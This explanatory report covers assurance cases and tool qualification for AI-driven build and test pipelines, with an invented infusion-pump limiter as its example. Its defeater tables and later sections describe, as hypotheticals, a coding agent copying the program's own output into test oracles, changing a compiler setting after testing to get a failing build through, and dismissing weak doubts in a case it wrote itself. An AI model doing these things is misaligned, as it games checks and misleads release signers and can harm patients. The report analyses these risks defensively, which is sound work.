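# Assurance evidence for AI-driven software build and test pipelines

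## What is an AI-driven build and test pipeline, and what is assurance evidence?

A build and test pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns a request for a software change into a program that people can run. Programmers write source code, colleagues review it, and automated services compile it, test it and pass it on for release. In an AI-driven pipeline, coding agents write, test, repair or approve some or all of the changes. Coding agents are language models that run in a loop with tools that let them edit files, run programs and react to the results.

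Assurance evidence is whatever gives people good reason to rely on the software a pipeline produces. The makers of a photo-sharing app can release it with little evidence and fix faults later. For software that controls brakes, aircraft or medical devices, the makers, and usually a regulator, want convincing evidence before anyone uses it.

The following chapters use an invented example of an infusion pump, which pushes a drug from a reservoir into a patient's vein. The manufacturer requires the pump never to deliver more than 10 ml in any 60 minutes, a requirement that can be read in more than one way. The pump's software contains a limiter, a short routine that records how much the motor has delivered and blocks any command that would take the total over the limit. A single coding agent writes the limiter, its tests and the build configuration, which determines what source code goes into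 the finished program and which checks must pass first.

### The conventional pipeline

Without AI, work on the limiter begins when somebody who knows the clinical risk writes down the requirement, a 10 ml limit. A software engineer restates it in terms that a program can act on. A programmer then writes the code and saves it as a commit, a recorded set of changes. To merge the commit into the shared program, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and comment on. In review, a colleague reads the proposed lines, asks about anything odd, and approves the change or sends it back.

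Next, a build service compiles the source code into instructions for the pump's processor, and a test service runs the result. Most teams automate both steps, a practice called continuous integration. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* describes it as automatically building and testing changes before a project accepts them. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* lists searches for leftover "to-do" notes, formatting checks, tests of the code itself, and integration tests of whether it works with the programs and services around it. A test of the limiter might simulate a patient who has received 9 ml in the past half hour, request 2 ml more, and check that the limiter refuses.

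The last step is release, when an authorized person decides that this version may go to hospitals. That person has probably not read the code. They base the decision on the records from the earlier steps: an approved review, a clean build, and a list of passing tests.

### The same change made by agents

Agents can now take instructions, work across many files, run the tests and submit the result for review. A model may therefore supply the product, the evidence about it, or the verdict on it at each step of the pump's pipeline.

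| Step | What an agent may do | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Expand the sentence about 10 ml into a detailed specification | Part of the product, and the yardstick for later checks |
| Code | Write the limiter | Product |
| Review | Read the change, comment on it, approve it | Evidence and verdict |
| Build | Write the build configuration, and edit it when the build fails | Product, and the list of checks that must pass |
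| Test | Choose inputs and expected results, run the tests, decide whether a failure lies in the code or in the test, and change either | Evidence and verdict |
| Release | Report that the change is ready | Verdict, unless a person decides |

Companies already work this way. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a five-month experiment at OpenAI in which a team built and shipped a product without typing any of its code. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote the application, tests, continuous-integration configuration, documentation and monitoring tools. The product had daily users inside the company and some external testers. A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, *Harness Engineering*, puts the product's size at more than a million lines.

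AI has also taken on some of the review and judgement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an automated reviewer based on the company's own model, Claude, reads proposed changes to the codebase before they can merge. Anthropic estimated that reviewing every change this way would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. That makes the reviewer useful, but it would still have missed about two thirds of those bugs. Anthropic also uses Claude to judge how often Claude completes coding work, so the model grading the work is from the same family as the model that wrote the code. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

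People remain in the loop, but their role has shifted. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review, and the company reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and reached a similar view of the wider field, that checking code has replaced writing it as the bottleneck in development.

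How much code agents write depends on what one counts. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines it merged into production code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The prospectus for its stock-market listing gives a figure above 90% for September 2026, but that figure refers to "contributions", which Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out the prospectus does not define. A contribution could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, so the two figures do not show a clear trend. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that the company's chief executive has since called the number "meaningless", saying that AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches.

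AI companies are not typical employers. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they said that agents had fully generated about 47% of their previous month's code, and that they had written 38% with some AI assistance and 27% by hand. (The averages add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges.) Only about 22% relied on agents for more than 80% of their code. GitHub, the largest host of source code, counts pull requests instead. According to its annual report, as summarised in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, or 110 million, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March.

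Software that can hurt people probably lags behind these averages. Engineers write much of the software inside devices in C and C++, and JetBrains found that developers in those two languages still wrote 38% of their code by hand, the most of any group. In a sample of public projects that GitHub sorted by industry, more than 40% of those in health care mentioned AI, but under 3% had agent-made pull requests. Manufacturers seldom publish the code of their devices, however, so public projects are a weak guide to AI use at a pump company.

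### The terms of assurance

A requirement describes what people want to be true in the world: no patient receives more than 10 ml in any 60 minutes. A **specification** describes what the software must do to bring that about, in terms of things it can observe and control. The limiter cannot see millilitres. It can count the steps of a motor. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, take over a distinction from the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson and write the relation as two conditions:

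S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S

R is the requirement, S the specification, W the assumptions about the world in which the software will run, and P the program. The left-hand condition means that the specification and the assumptions together guarantee the requirement. The right-hand condition means that the program satisfies the specification. If each motor step delivers 0.01 ml (W), a specification that allows at most 1,000 steps in any 60 minutes (S) guarantees the 10 ml limit (R). But if the motor in the finished pump delivers 0.012 ml per step, a program that satisfies S can still give the patient 12 ml.

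**Verification** is showing that the program meets its specification, P ⊨ S, by testing, analysis, review or mathematical proof. The records of this work, such as test logs and review reports, are verification evidence. **Validation** is checking whether the specified product does what people need under real conditions. An engineer who validates the pump by running it into a beaker for an hour and weighing the fluid would find the extra 2 ml, which even a careful comparison of the code with the 1,000-step specification would not reveal.

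A **test oracle** is whatever determines whether a test's output is correct. In the test with 9 ml delivered and 2 ml requested, the oracle is the expected result, "refuse". A test that rejects correct behaviour because its expected result is wrong is a false oracle. In a conventional pipeline, a tester supplies the oracle by reading the specification and working out by hand what should happen, whereas in an agent-run pipeline the model commonly supplies it.

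**Certification** is a formal decision by an authority, such as an aviation regulator, that a product meets the rules for its use. The applicant submits evidence, and the authority decides which activities satisfy which of its objectives. If the applicant wants to rely on a tool without checking all its output by other means, the authority may also ask for tool qualification, a demonstration that the tool is reliable enough for that use.

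An **assurance case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The main claim in the pump's case would be the 10 ml limit, supported by narrower claims (the limiter counts every step, each step delivers a known volume, nothing can bypass the limiter), each with its own evidence. A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of the case, such as the discovery that nobody had measured the volume of a motor step.

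### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

Product evidence concerns the program itself. Examples are test results from this exact build of the limiter, a proof about its source code and the weight of fluid in the beaker. Process evidence concerns how the program was made, such as who wrote it, who reviewed it and with what training, which compiler they used, and whether the testers worked from the specification or from the code. It includes any attestation, which is a signed statement of how and from what someone produced a piece of software.

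Engineers want both kinds of evidence because product evidence, though direct, nearly always covers too little. Take a simplified pump that accepts one of eleven dose commands each minute. In one hour it could receive any of 11⁶⁰ sequences of commands, roughly a 3 followed by 62 zeros, and no test suite can try more than a tiny fraction of them. A proof can sometimes cover them all, but only for properties that someone has stated precisely. For the rest, engineers rely on evidence about the process. If competent people followed a disciplined method, the untested part of the program is less likely to contain a serious fault. This inference is indirect and draws on decades of experience of how people make mistakes and how colleagues catch them.

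A pull request labeled "approved" used to imply that a colleague had read the change. In a pipeline that uses AI agents, the label may instead record a model's output, and the experience that led people to trust the label does not automatically apply to a model's approval.

New kinds of process evidence have also appeared, mostly averages. Examples include Anthropic's session success rate and the one-third fall in code rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a fault) that Pichai cited for Google. GitHub found that 90% of agent-started pull requests in September merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of those with no detected agent. Such numbers help a company decide whether to adopt agents, but they are much weaker evidence for releasing a particular limiter, because a pipeline with an excellent average can still produce a bad one. The merge rate is weaker still, because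 it measures whether projects accepted the changes, not whether the changes were correct.

A test's origin also affects how strong its result is as evidence. A log of 200 passing tests is product evidence about the limiter, but its strength depends on two facts about the process: who chose the inputs and expected results, and how they understood the specification.

### One source for the software and the grounds for trusting it

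Sion and April describe the usual agent workflow as a loop. The agent reads the specification, interprets it, and writes both the program and the tests from that interpretation. It then interprets any test failures and revises its work until every test passes, and finally reports that the change is ready. The person responsible for release receives a row of passing checks that the agent itself has made, selected or adjusted.

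This can go wrong without bad intent or careless coding. Suppose the agent takes its figure for the motor step, 0.01 ml, from an outdated data sheet. The limiter allows 1,000 steps, and the tests use the same figure to convert steps into millilitres and confirm that the total never exceeds 10. A reviewing model that receives the agent's notes finds that the code, tests and notes agree. Every check passes, but the pump can deliver 12 ml. This is a common-mode failure, in which supposedly separate items fail together on the same input, often from a shared cause.

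Software engineering has long dealt with this problem by keeping builders and checkers apart. Sion and April cite the standard advice that programmers should not test their own programs, and standards for critical software that require verifiers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. Practice has never fully matched this ideal. Programmers have always written many of the tests for their own code, and a whole team can share a misunderstanding. But in a conventional pump company, the reviewer, the system tester and the person who signs the release each interpret the requirement for themselves, and any of them may ask where the 0.01 came from. In an AI-driven pipeline, one model can fill all these roles using a single interpretation of the requirement.

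A flawless limiter and one that delivers 12 ml would reach the release decision with the same passing checks. This is a problem even if agents write good code. Many of Anthropic's staff consider Claude's code about as good as their colleagues', and the agent in the example may well have found the right data sheet and written a flawless limiter.

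## What must an assurance case for the pipeline argue?

An assurance case sets out why anyone should believe a pipeline's passing checks, so that other people can examine the reasoning. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) builds a case from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about a property of the system, such as "the limiter allows at most 1,000 motor steps in any 60 minutes". The evidence for a claim can be established facts, assumptions, or smaller claims with cases of their own. The argument links the evidence to the claim. It may be deterministic, like a proof that code meets its specification; probabilistic, like a failure rate estimated from random tests; or qualitative, like an appeal to the skill of the staff.

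*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces this structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who called the link between data and claim a warrant. For the pump, the data might be 200 passing tests, and the claim might be that the limiter respects its limit. The warrant is the belief that at least one test would have failed if the limiter did not respect its limit. Companies seldom write that belief down when experienced testers chose the tests, but somebody has to state and defend it when an agent chose them.

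Bishop and Bloomfield also allow two or more independent arguments for one claim, so that a flaw in one need not invalidate the claim. A proof about the limiter's source code and a test that runs the pump into a beaker for an hour would be independent, because a mistake in the proof cannot affect the measured weight of the fluid.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York devised one widely used method, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six main symbols. A rectangle holds a goal, GSN's word for a claim. A circle holds a solution, which refers to an item of evidence. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how smaller goals together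 support a larger one. The remaining symbols hold context (the conditions under which a claim applies), assumptions (statements the author deliberately leaves unsupported) and justifications (reasons for choosing a step or a wording).

A goal must be a complete sentence that is either true or false, while a solution must be a noun phrase. "Test log for release 4.2" is a solution, and it proves nothing until a goal above it states what the log should show. The diagram must also contain no loops, so an author may not cite both the tests as proof that the specification is right and the specification as proof that the tests are right.

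That rule covers only the arrows drawn in the diagram. If one agent wrote both the code and the tests from the same misreading, the diagram can still be a tidy tree that doesn't show its branches' common origin. SCSC itself cautions that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter method, in which the case records reasons to doubt it as well as reasons to believe it. In common practice, sub-claims only make the main claim likely, but Bloomfield and Rushby want them to guarantee it wherever possible. For example, if an argument deals with four threats to the pump, it needs a "side claim" that there are no others. That claim will usually be hard to support, but writing it down gives critics something specific to challenge.

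They also ask how well each item of evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if c is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

Take the claim that 1,000 motor steps deliver 10 ml. Suppose an engineer weighs the fluid from 1,000 steps and gets the right weight. If the probability of that result is 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.05 when it is false, the measure is 0.9, close to its maximum of 1. Now suppose the evidence is a data sheet for the previous motor. It lists 0.01 ml per step whatever the new motor delivers, so the two probabilities are equal and the measure is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers on these judgements. They think that asking the question and answering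 with words such as "low" or "high" is enough to expose weak evidence.

The outdated data sheet is an undercutting defeater because it means the evidence no longer supports the claim, without showing that the claim is false. A beaker holding 12 ml would be a rebutting defeater because it would contradict the claim.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to handle a doubt about a claim, called a defeater. The doubted claim becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. Investigators can then refute the defeater with evidence of their own, accept it openly as a residual risk if the risk is small enough, or sustain it. If they sustain it, the team must change the assurance case and perhaps the product. The case is incomplete until they have done one of these for every defeater.

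"Unsupported" is deliberately weaker than "false". If the pump's specification turns out to be wrong, the team loses its reason for believing the top claim, but the claim might still be true. The pump might never exceed 10 ml, perhaps because no doctor ever orders that much.

### A case for the limiter

Suppose the manufacturer wants to ship release 4.2 of the pump's software. The top claim of its assurance case is "A pump running release 4.2 delivers no more than 10 ml in any 60 minutes." The context specifies the pump model, motor, tubing and hospital setting, and defines "any 60 minutes" as every 60-minute span, whenever it begins.

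The context also limits what the case covers. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways an infusion pump can do harm, including wrong dose entry, late detection of a blocked line and misleading alarms. A patient may also be so sensitive to a drug that 10 ml is too much. The claim about release 4.2 covers none of this, so a manufacturer would need further claims before calling the pump safe.

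Four sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is right: software that keeps to it will keep the patient within 10 ml | A clinician's signed reading of the requirement; the volume of a motor step, measured on production pumps; an analysis of how fluid can reach the patient | The agent's detailed specification counts steps by clock hour, so a patient could receive 10 ml just before ten o'clock and 10 ml just after |
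| The code meets the specification | Test results, code analysis, review records or a proof, covering every route from a dose command to the motor | A power cut resets the step count, so the limiter forgets 9 ml that the patient has already received |
| The evidence can detect faults | A record of where the tests' expected results came from; the results of running the same checks on copies of the limiter with deliberate faults | The agent obtained the expected results by running the limiter and copying its output |
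| The evidence belongs to this release | Records that connect the source code, the build settings, the tested program and the program in the pump | An agent changed a compiler setting after the last test run to get a failing build through |

The first two sub-claims correspond to the two conditions in the previous chapter, S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S. The third justifies moving from clean results to the claim about the code. The fourth establishes that the program the argument describes is the one in the pump. Bloomfield and Rushby use a similar set in an example, where a test process is sound if the oracle is sound, the procedure is sound, and "the tested software is the actual software".

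The pump's case also needs a side claim that every command to the motor passes through the limiter and that fluid moves only when the motor turns. An engineer who knows pumps would probably challenge the second part, since gravity can draw fluid through a badly fitted line. The team would then have to cite a valve that prevents this, or narrow the top claim.

The power-cut defeater shows how the case changes in use. A reviewer writes, "I think the count is lost on restart," and the claim that the code meets its specification becomes unsupported, along with the top claim. An engineer delivers 9 ml, pulls the plug, restarts the pump and requests 2 ml more. The limiter allows it, which sustains the defeater. A programmer, or an agent, changes the limiter to keep its count in permanent memory, and the engineer repeats the test successfully. The defeater stays in the file with its history, so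 the next reviewer with the same worry can see the answer. But the old test results are for the program as it was before the repair, so the team must reopen the fourth sub-claim.

### One release or every release

All the evidence in that case concerns one version of the software. A company whose agents produce many changes a day might prefer to argue once that "this pipeline produces acceptable releases", and then let each release through without a full case. This is a much larger claim, because it covers changes that nobody has requested yet and so nobody can inspect. The only possible direct evidence is the pipeline's record on other changes, so the argument has to be statistical.

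Suppose that a fraction p of the pipeline's releases are unacceptable and that releases succeed or fail independently. The chance that N releases in a row are all acceptable is then (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 1%, that chance first falls below 5% at N = 299, so a company needs 299 consecutive acceptable releases before it can claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% are unacceptable. To claim fewer than 0.1%, it needs 2,995. A pump maker with one release a month would take almost 25 years to reach 299, though it could get there sooner by running the pipeline on trial changes that never go to hospitals.

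The record of past releases must also include every failure. In their example of statistical testing, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if the failures along the way are ignored. The tests must also resemble real use. Three hundred corrections to the wording on the pump's screen would be poor grounds for trusting the pipeline with the limiter's timing. Finally, somebody has to use some means other than the pipeline's own checks to determine whether each past release was acceptable. Otherwise, the record will show only that the releases passed those checks.

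The pipeline must also stay the same while the record builds up, which is hard to ensure when another company maintains the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers may update such models outside the system owner's control, which undermines the assumption that an approved configuration stays fixed. After an update, the 299 good releases are evidence about the old pipeline. The formula's independence assumption is also doubtful, because a model that gets the pump's clock wrong may make the same mistake in every change that involves time.

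A pipeline with an excellent record can still produce a bad release, so the record cannot replace the assurance case for release 4.2. It can serve as process evidence within that case, alongside evidence about the limiter.

### Objections to assurance cases

People who build a case for their own product tend to notice the evidence in its favour. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) prominently raises this objection, and *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the danger. They write that outside reviewers are a good defence but usually arrive late, so the people writing the case should look for defeaters from the beginning. They also suggest having a separate team write a counter-case,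 which argues that the top claim is false. That team has the easier task because a single strong defeater is enough. Counter-cases are a sensible remedy, but Bloomfield and Rushby said their usefulness still needed to be evaluated.

An assurance case can also become paperwork that misses real dangers. Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, in September 2006, although the fleet had a safety case. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces the verdict of Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review. He found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that they treated the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise, which missed the key dangers. He also concluded that a careful case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss, so the accident is evidence against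 bad cases more than against the method. Eight years before the accident, Bishop and Bloomfield had warned against treating the case as a "bolt-on" to a finished system and advised engineers to develop it together with the design. A team whose coding agent has performed well for a year could easily make the same mistake of assuming that a good record means the system is safe.

Whether good cases make products safer is harder to establish. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson calls this statement bold in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Drilling at sea is dangerous under any form of regulation, so comparing industries cannot isolate the effect of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field, concede in *Safety Cases* that there is little empirical evidence of benefit. They add that most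 safety activities lack such evidence because their effects are so hard to measure, and that the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

There is also no agreed way to turn confidence in the parts of a case into confidence in the whole. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a review in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods and showed, by varying the original papers' own examples, that every method could produce implausible results. Assurance 2.0 avoids part of the problem by requiring sub-claims that together guarantee the main claim. If confidence in each of the pump's four sub-claims is 95% and the sub-claims are independent, confidence in the main claim is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If they are not independent, adding the four 5% doubts gives a total doubt of at most 20%, so confidence is at least 80%. The second calculation is safer for an AI-driven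 pipeline, where one misreading can affect several sub-claims at once.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 95% figures are still somebody's judgement. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) now assess a case by its logic, its probabilities, how well it has stood up to challenge, and the risks that remain, instead of looking for a single number. Others are still working on calculating confidence. *Certus* (2025), a language for assessing assurance cases, represents confidence in claims and in defeaters as a matter of degree. A regulator who receives the pump's case today would have good reason to read the argument and ignore any overall percentage.

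### Models as authors and reviewers of the case

Assurance cases take a great deal of work. Bishop and Bloomfield report that assessing the software of a reactor protection system at Darlington, in Canada, took around 50 person-years, probably more than it took to write the software. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues note in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. No company could repeat such work for every change an agent makes, so companies may want a model to write the case too.

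Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering. Fourteen dealt with assurance cases and defeaters. Of these, nine relied mainly on prompting a model, two gave the model documents to search, and three were discussion papers. Across all the prompting studies in the review, models quickly produced useful candidate hazards and safety requirements, but they missed rare hazards, repeated themselves and left assumptions unstated.

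Some of this work uses language models to attack a case. *CoDefeater* (2024) has them find defeaters, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) tests an OpenAI model on the same task, with separate categories for doubts about a claim, about the evidence and about the inference between them. For the limiter, a model would have to produce a defeater as specific as the lost step count, because a general one such as "the testing may be incomplete" applies to every case and gives an engineer nothing to investigate.

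Yu and colleagues had four language models review GSN assurance cases from health care, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from them, and scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. Most of the models reviewed fairly well, but they sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too general to help, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

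Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the ranking is out of date. The choice of measures matters more for the pump than the ranking does, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative and still miss the one flaw that would hurt a patient. A better experiment would plant known defeaters, such as the outdated data sheet, in a set of cases and count how many the model finds and how many false alarms it raises. Qualified engineers would review the same cases for comparison. The cases should be unpublished because, as Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn, public examples may already be in a model's training data. SCSC's standard, for example, includes part of a case for an insulin pump.

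When the model that built the limiter also writes its assurance case, the argument rests on the model's reading of the requirement, and better scores would not change that. If the model took "any 60 minutes" to mean a clock hour, that reading will appear in the case as context, where it looks like an agreed definition.

The format offers little protection against omissions. Bloomfield and colleagues designed their tool to treat each step of an argument as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater to it. This default is reasonable when engineers with different backgrounds are looking for problems. When a model writes the case and is also its only critic, the absence of open defeaters may mean only that the model failed to raise the relevant doubts. A model could also fill the case with weak doubts and dismiss them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters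 and recommends recording the reasons for each defeater, especially when somebody dismisses it, so that reviewers can check them.

Habli and colleagues also raise the possibility that safety cases work partly by making engineers understand their own system better, which might not happen if a machine did the writing. A detailed and coherent case for the pump used to be at least a sign that somebody had thought hard about the pump. A model can now produce the same document in minutes without anyone at the company having done that thinking.

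However, raising a doubt carries different risks from dismissing one. If the agent that wrote the limiter suggests that a power cut might erase the count, an engineer can test this by cutting the power, so the suggestion is useful whatever its source. But accepting the same agent's report that the count survives a power cut removes a doubt from the case without adding evidence. The manufacturer can therefore let any model add defeaters to the case, but should require a named engineer to close them using evidence that does not depend on the agent's account.

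## What do safety standards require of software tools?

Engineers relied on software tools for part of their evidence long before coding agents existed. A compiler defect can introduce an error into the finished product, and a test tool defect can hide an existing one. Safety standards therefore specify when a project may rely on a tool's output and what the project must show first.

The aviation rules are in DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent ED-12C. DO-178C lists objectives for planning, writing and checking aircraft software, and a companion document, DO-330, covers tools. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C and DO-330 as an acceptable way to comply with its regulations,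 but not the only one.

### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a project must qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody otherwise verifies its output. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* describes qualification as an exchange in which work on the tool replaces systematic checking of its output. The tool must give at least as much confidence as the activity it replaces.

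Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, reproduces three questions that the FAA used with the previous edition, DO-178B. A tool needs qualification only if the answer to all of them is yes:

1. Can the tool insert an error into the aircraft's software, or fail to detect one within the scope of its use?
2. Will the tool's output go without the verification that the standard specifies?
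3. Does the project use the output to meet or replace one of the standard's objectives?

A compiler can insert errors, but engineers normally test the compiled program, so the answer to the second question is no and the compiler needs no qualification. Projects have used many development tools without qualification for the same reason. Kornecki saw little incentive to qualify such a tool when checking its output took much less effort and led to the same outcome.

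A tool is also qualified only for a specific use on a specific project. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* explains that vendors sell packs of test cases and template documents to help with qualification, but the organisation developing the application must still show that the tool is suitable for that application. A general safety certificate from a testing company has no bearing on a project under DO-330.

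### Criteria and levels in aviation

DO-178C grades software by how much harm its failure could do, from Level A (catastrophic) down to Level D (minor). It then classifies each tool by what an error in the tool could do to the software.

Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so a defect in the tool could insert an error into that software. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) gives the main and perhaps only example as a code generator, which translates a design model into source code, or a similar tool that generates configuration files.

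Criterion 3 covers a tool that can miss an error but cannot insert one, when the project claims credit only for the check the tool performs. One of Pothon's examples is a program that checks source code against a coding standard. It replaces the engineers' manual check and no other work.

Criterion 2 covers the same kind of tool when the project also uses its output to justify dropping another activity. Suppose an analysis tool shows that no calculation in the limiter can overflow, or produce a number larger than the processor can store. Criterion 3 applies if the team uses this result only to replace a manual search for overflows, but Criterion 2 applies if the team also omits tests of how the limiter behaves after an overflow. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several verification "filters", each of which may catch errors that another misses. A Criterion 2 claim removes one of these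 filters, so the tool has to meet a higher standard.

The software level and the criterion together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the most demanding and TQL-5 the least.

| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when the project also drops another activity because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
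| Criterion 3: miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

LDRA publishes the same levels, which agree with those in the FAA's circular. The circular maps DO-178B's tool categories to the new criteria.

A Criterion 3 tool needs only TQL-5, even for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. This low level makes sense if other checks are likely to catch errors the tool misses, which requires those checks to be separate from the tool.

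### What the applicant has to supply

DO-330 divides the work between the tool's user and its developer. The user's central document is the Tool Operational Requirements, which state what the tool must do on the project, what environment it must run in, and how it should respond to abnormal conditions. LDRA adds that these requirements must be detailed enough to show that the tool's output corresponds to the work it replaces. For a tool that measures test coverage, one requirement might be to report every code branch that no test has exercised.

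At TQL-5 almost all the objectives fall on the user, who has to:

- state in the project's certification plan why the tool needs qualification, at which level, and for what credit;
- write the operational requirements and review them;
- install the tool in the environment where the engineers will use it;
- test the tool there against the operational requirements;
- validate the requirements and the tool, by checking that the requirements cover everything the claimed credit depends on and that the tool meets the project's needs in use.

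The last step matters because a tool can meet its written requirements and still be unsuitable for the project. For example, a coverage tool might report every untested branch in C code, as required, but not cover the part of the limiter written in assembly language.

The user must also provide a plan and a summary of the results, keep configuration and quality-assurance records, and analyse the tool's known problems for any that affect the operational requirements. Pothon concedes that this analysis may be difficult without information from the vendor. TQL-5 does not otherwise depend on the vendor's cooperation, since it requires no data from the tool's development.

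TQL-4 does require such data. The developer's requirements must describe every function of the tool, including those the user does not need, and somebody must verify that the tool complies with them. The developer must also supply more detail about the tool's architecture. At TQL-1, the tests must exercise each function of the external components that the tool uses, such as routines for managing files and memory. Pothon estimates that qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as the aircraft software itself. Kornecki also found that vendors treat their translation algorithms as intellectual property and rarely disclose them. He thought qualification would most likely fail unless the tool was made in-house or its vendor could reveal the design.

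A team that cannot assemble the evidence for TQL-4 can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim credit only for the check the tool performs. If records of the tool in use later show that some other verification activity never finds errors, the team can propose dropping that activity and offer the records as part of the case for TQL-4.

A project can reuse an earlier tool qualification unchanged only if the tool's version, operational requirements and environment are the same and the new use doesn't need a higher qualification level. After a workstation upgrade, the user may be able to repeat a few checks without involving the tool's developer. A change to the tool itself requires an analysis of what to verify again.

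DO-330 also allows a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. According to Pothon, the checking tool must then cover all the verification objectives that apply to the output, engineers must configure it correctly, and the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with it. The applicant must also ensure that a single error does not affect both tools, and can support this by using separate development teams or different technical approaches. A software library that both tools use needs particular attention, because one defect in the library could both cause an error and prevent the checker from detecting it.

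### NASA's trial qualifications

Tools for formal methods, which use mathematics to establish properties of programs, had rarely gone through this process, so NASA, encouraged by the FAA, commissioned trials between 2014 and 2016. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes one in which Kestrel Technology, working with Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies, simulated the qualification of two tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk. Java PathFinder is a model checker, which searches the states a program can reach for any that violate a stated property. CodeHawk is an abstract interpretation engine, which calculates with ranges of values instead of single values. It might treat the limiter's step count as "anything from 0 to 1,000", so that one analysis covers many possible runs.

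*Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, covers an assessment of theory, the two simulated qualifications, and a study of tool chains. The theoretical part assessed what could undermine soundness in three categories of formal tool. A sound analyser never reports that a program is free of a given kind of error when the error is present. Testing can show that an analyser gave the right answer on sample programs, but it cannot establish soundness for every program. An applicant who relies on soundness therefore has to justify the mathematical method as well as test the software that implements it.

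Chains of tools pose a risk when a project uses one program to translate the source code and another to analyse the translation. If the translator drops a line, even a sound analyser can approve a program that differs from the one in the aircraft. Bush and colleagues investigated ways to reduce this risk.

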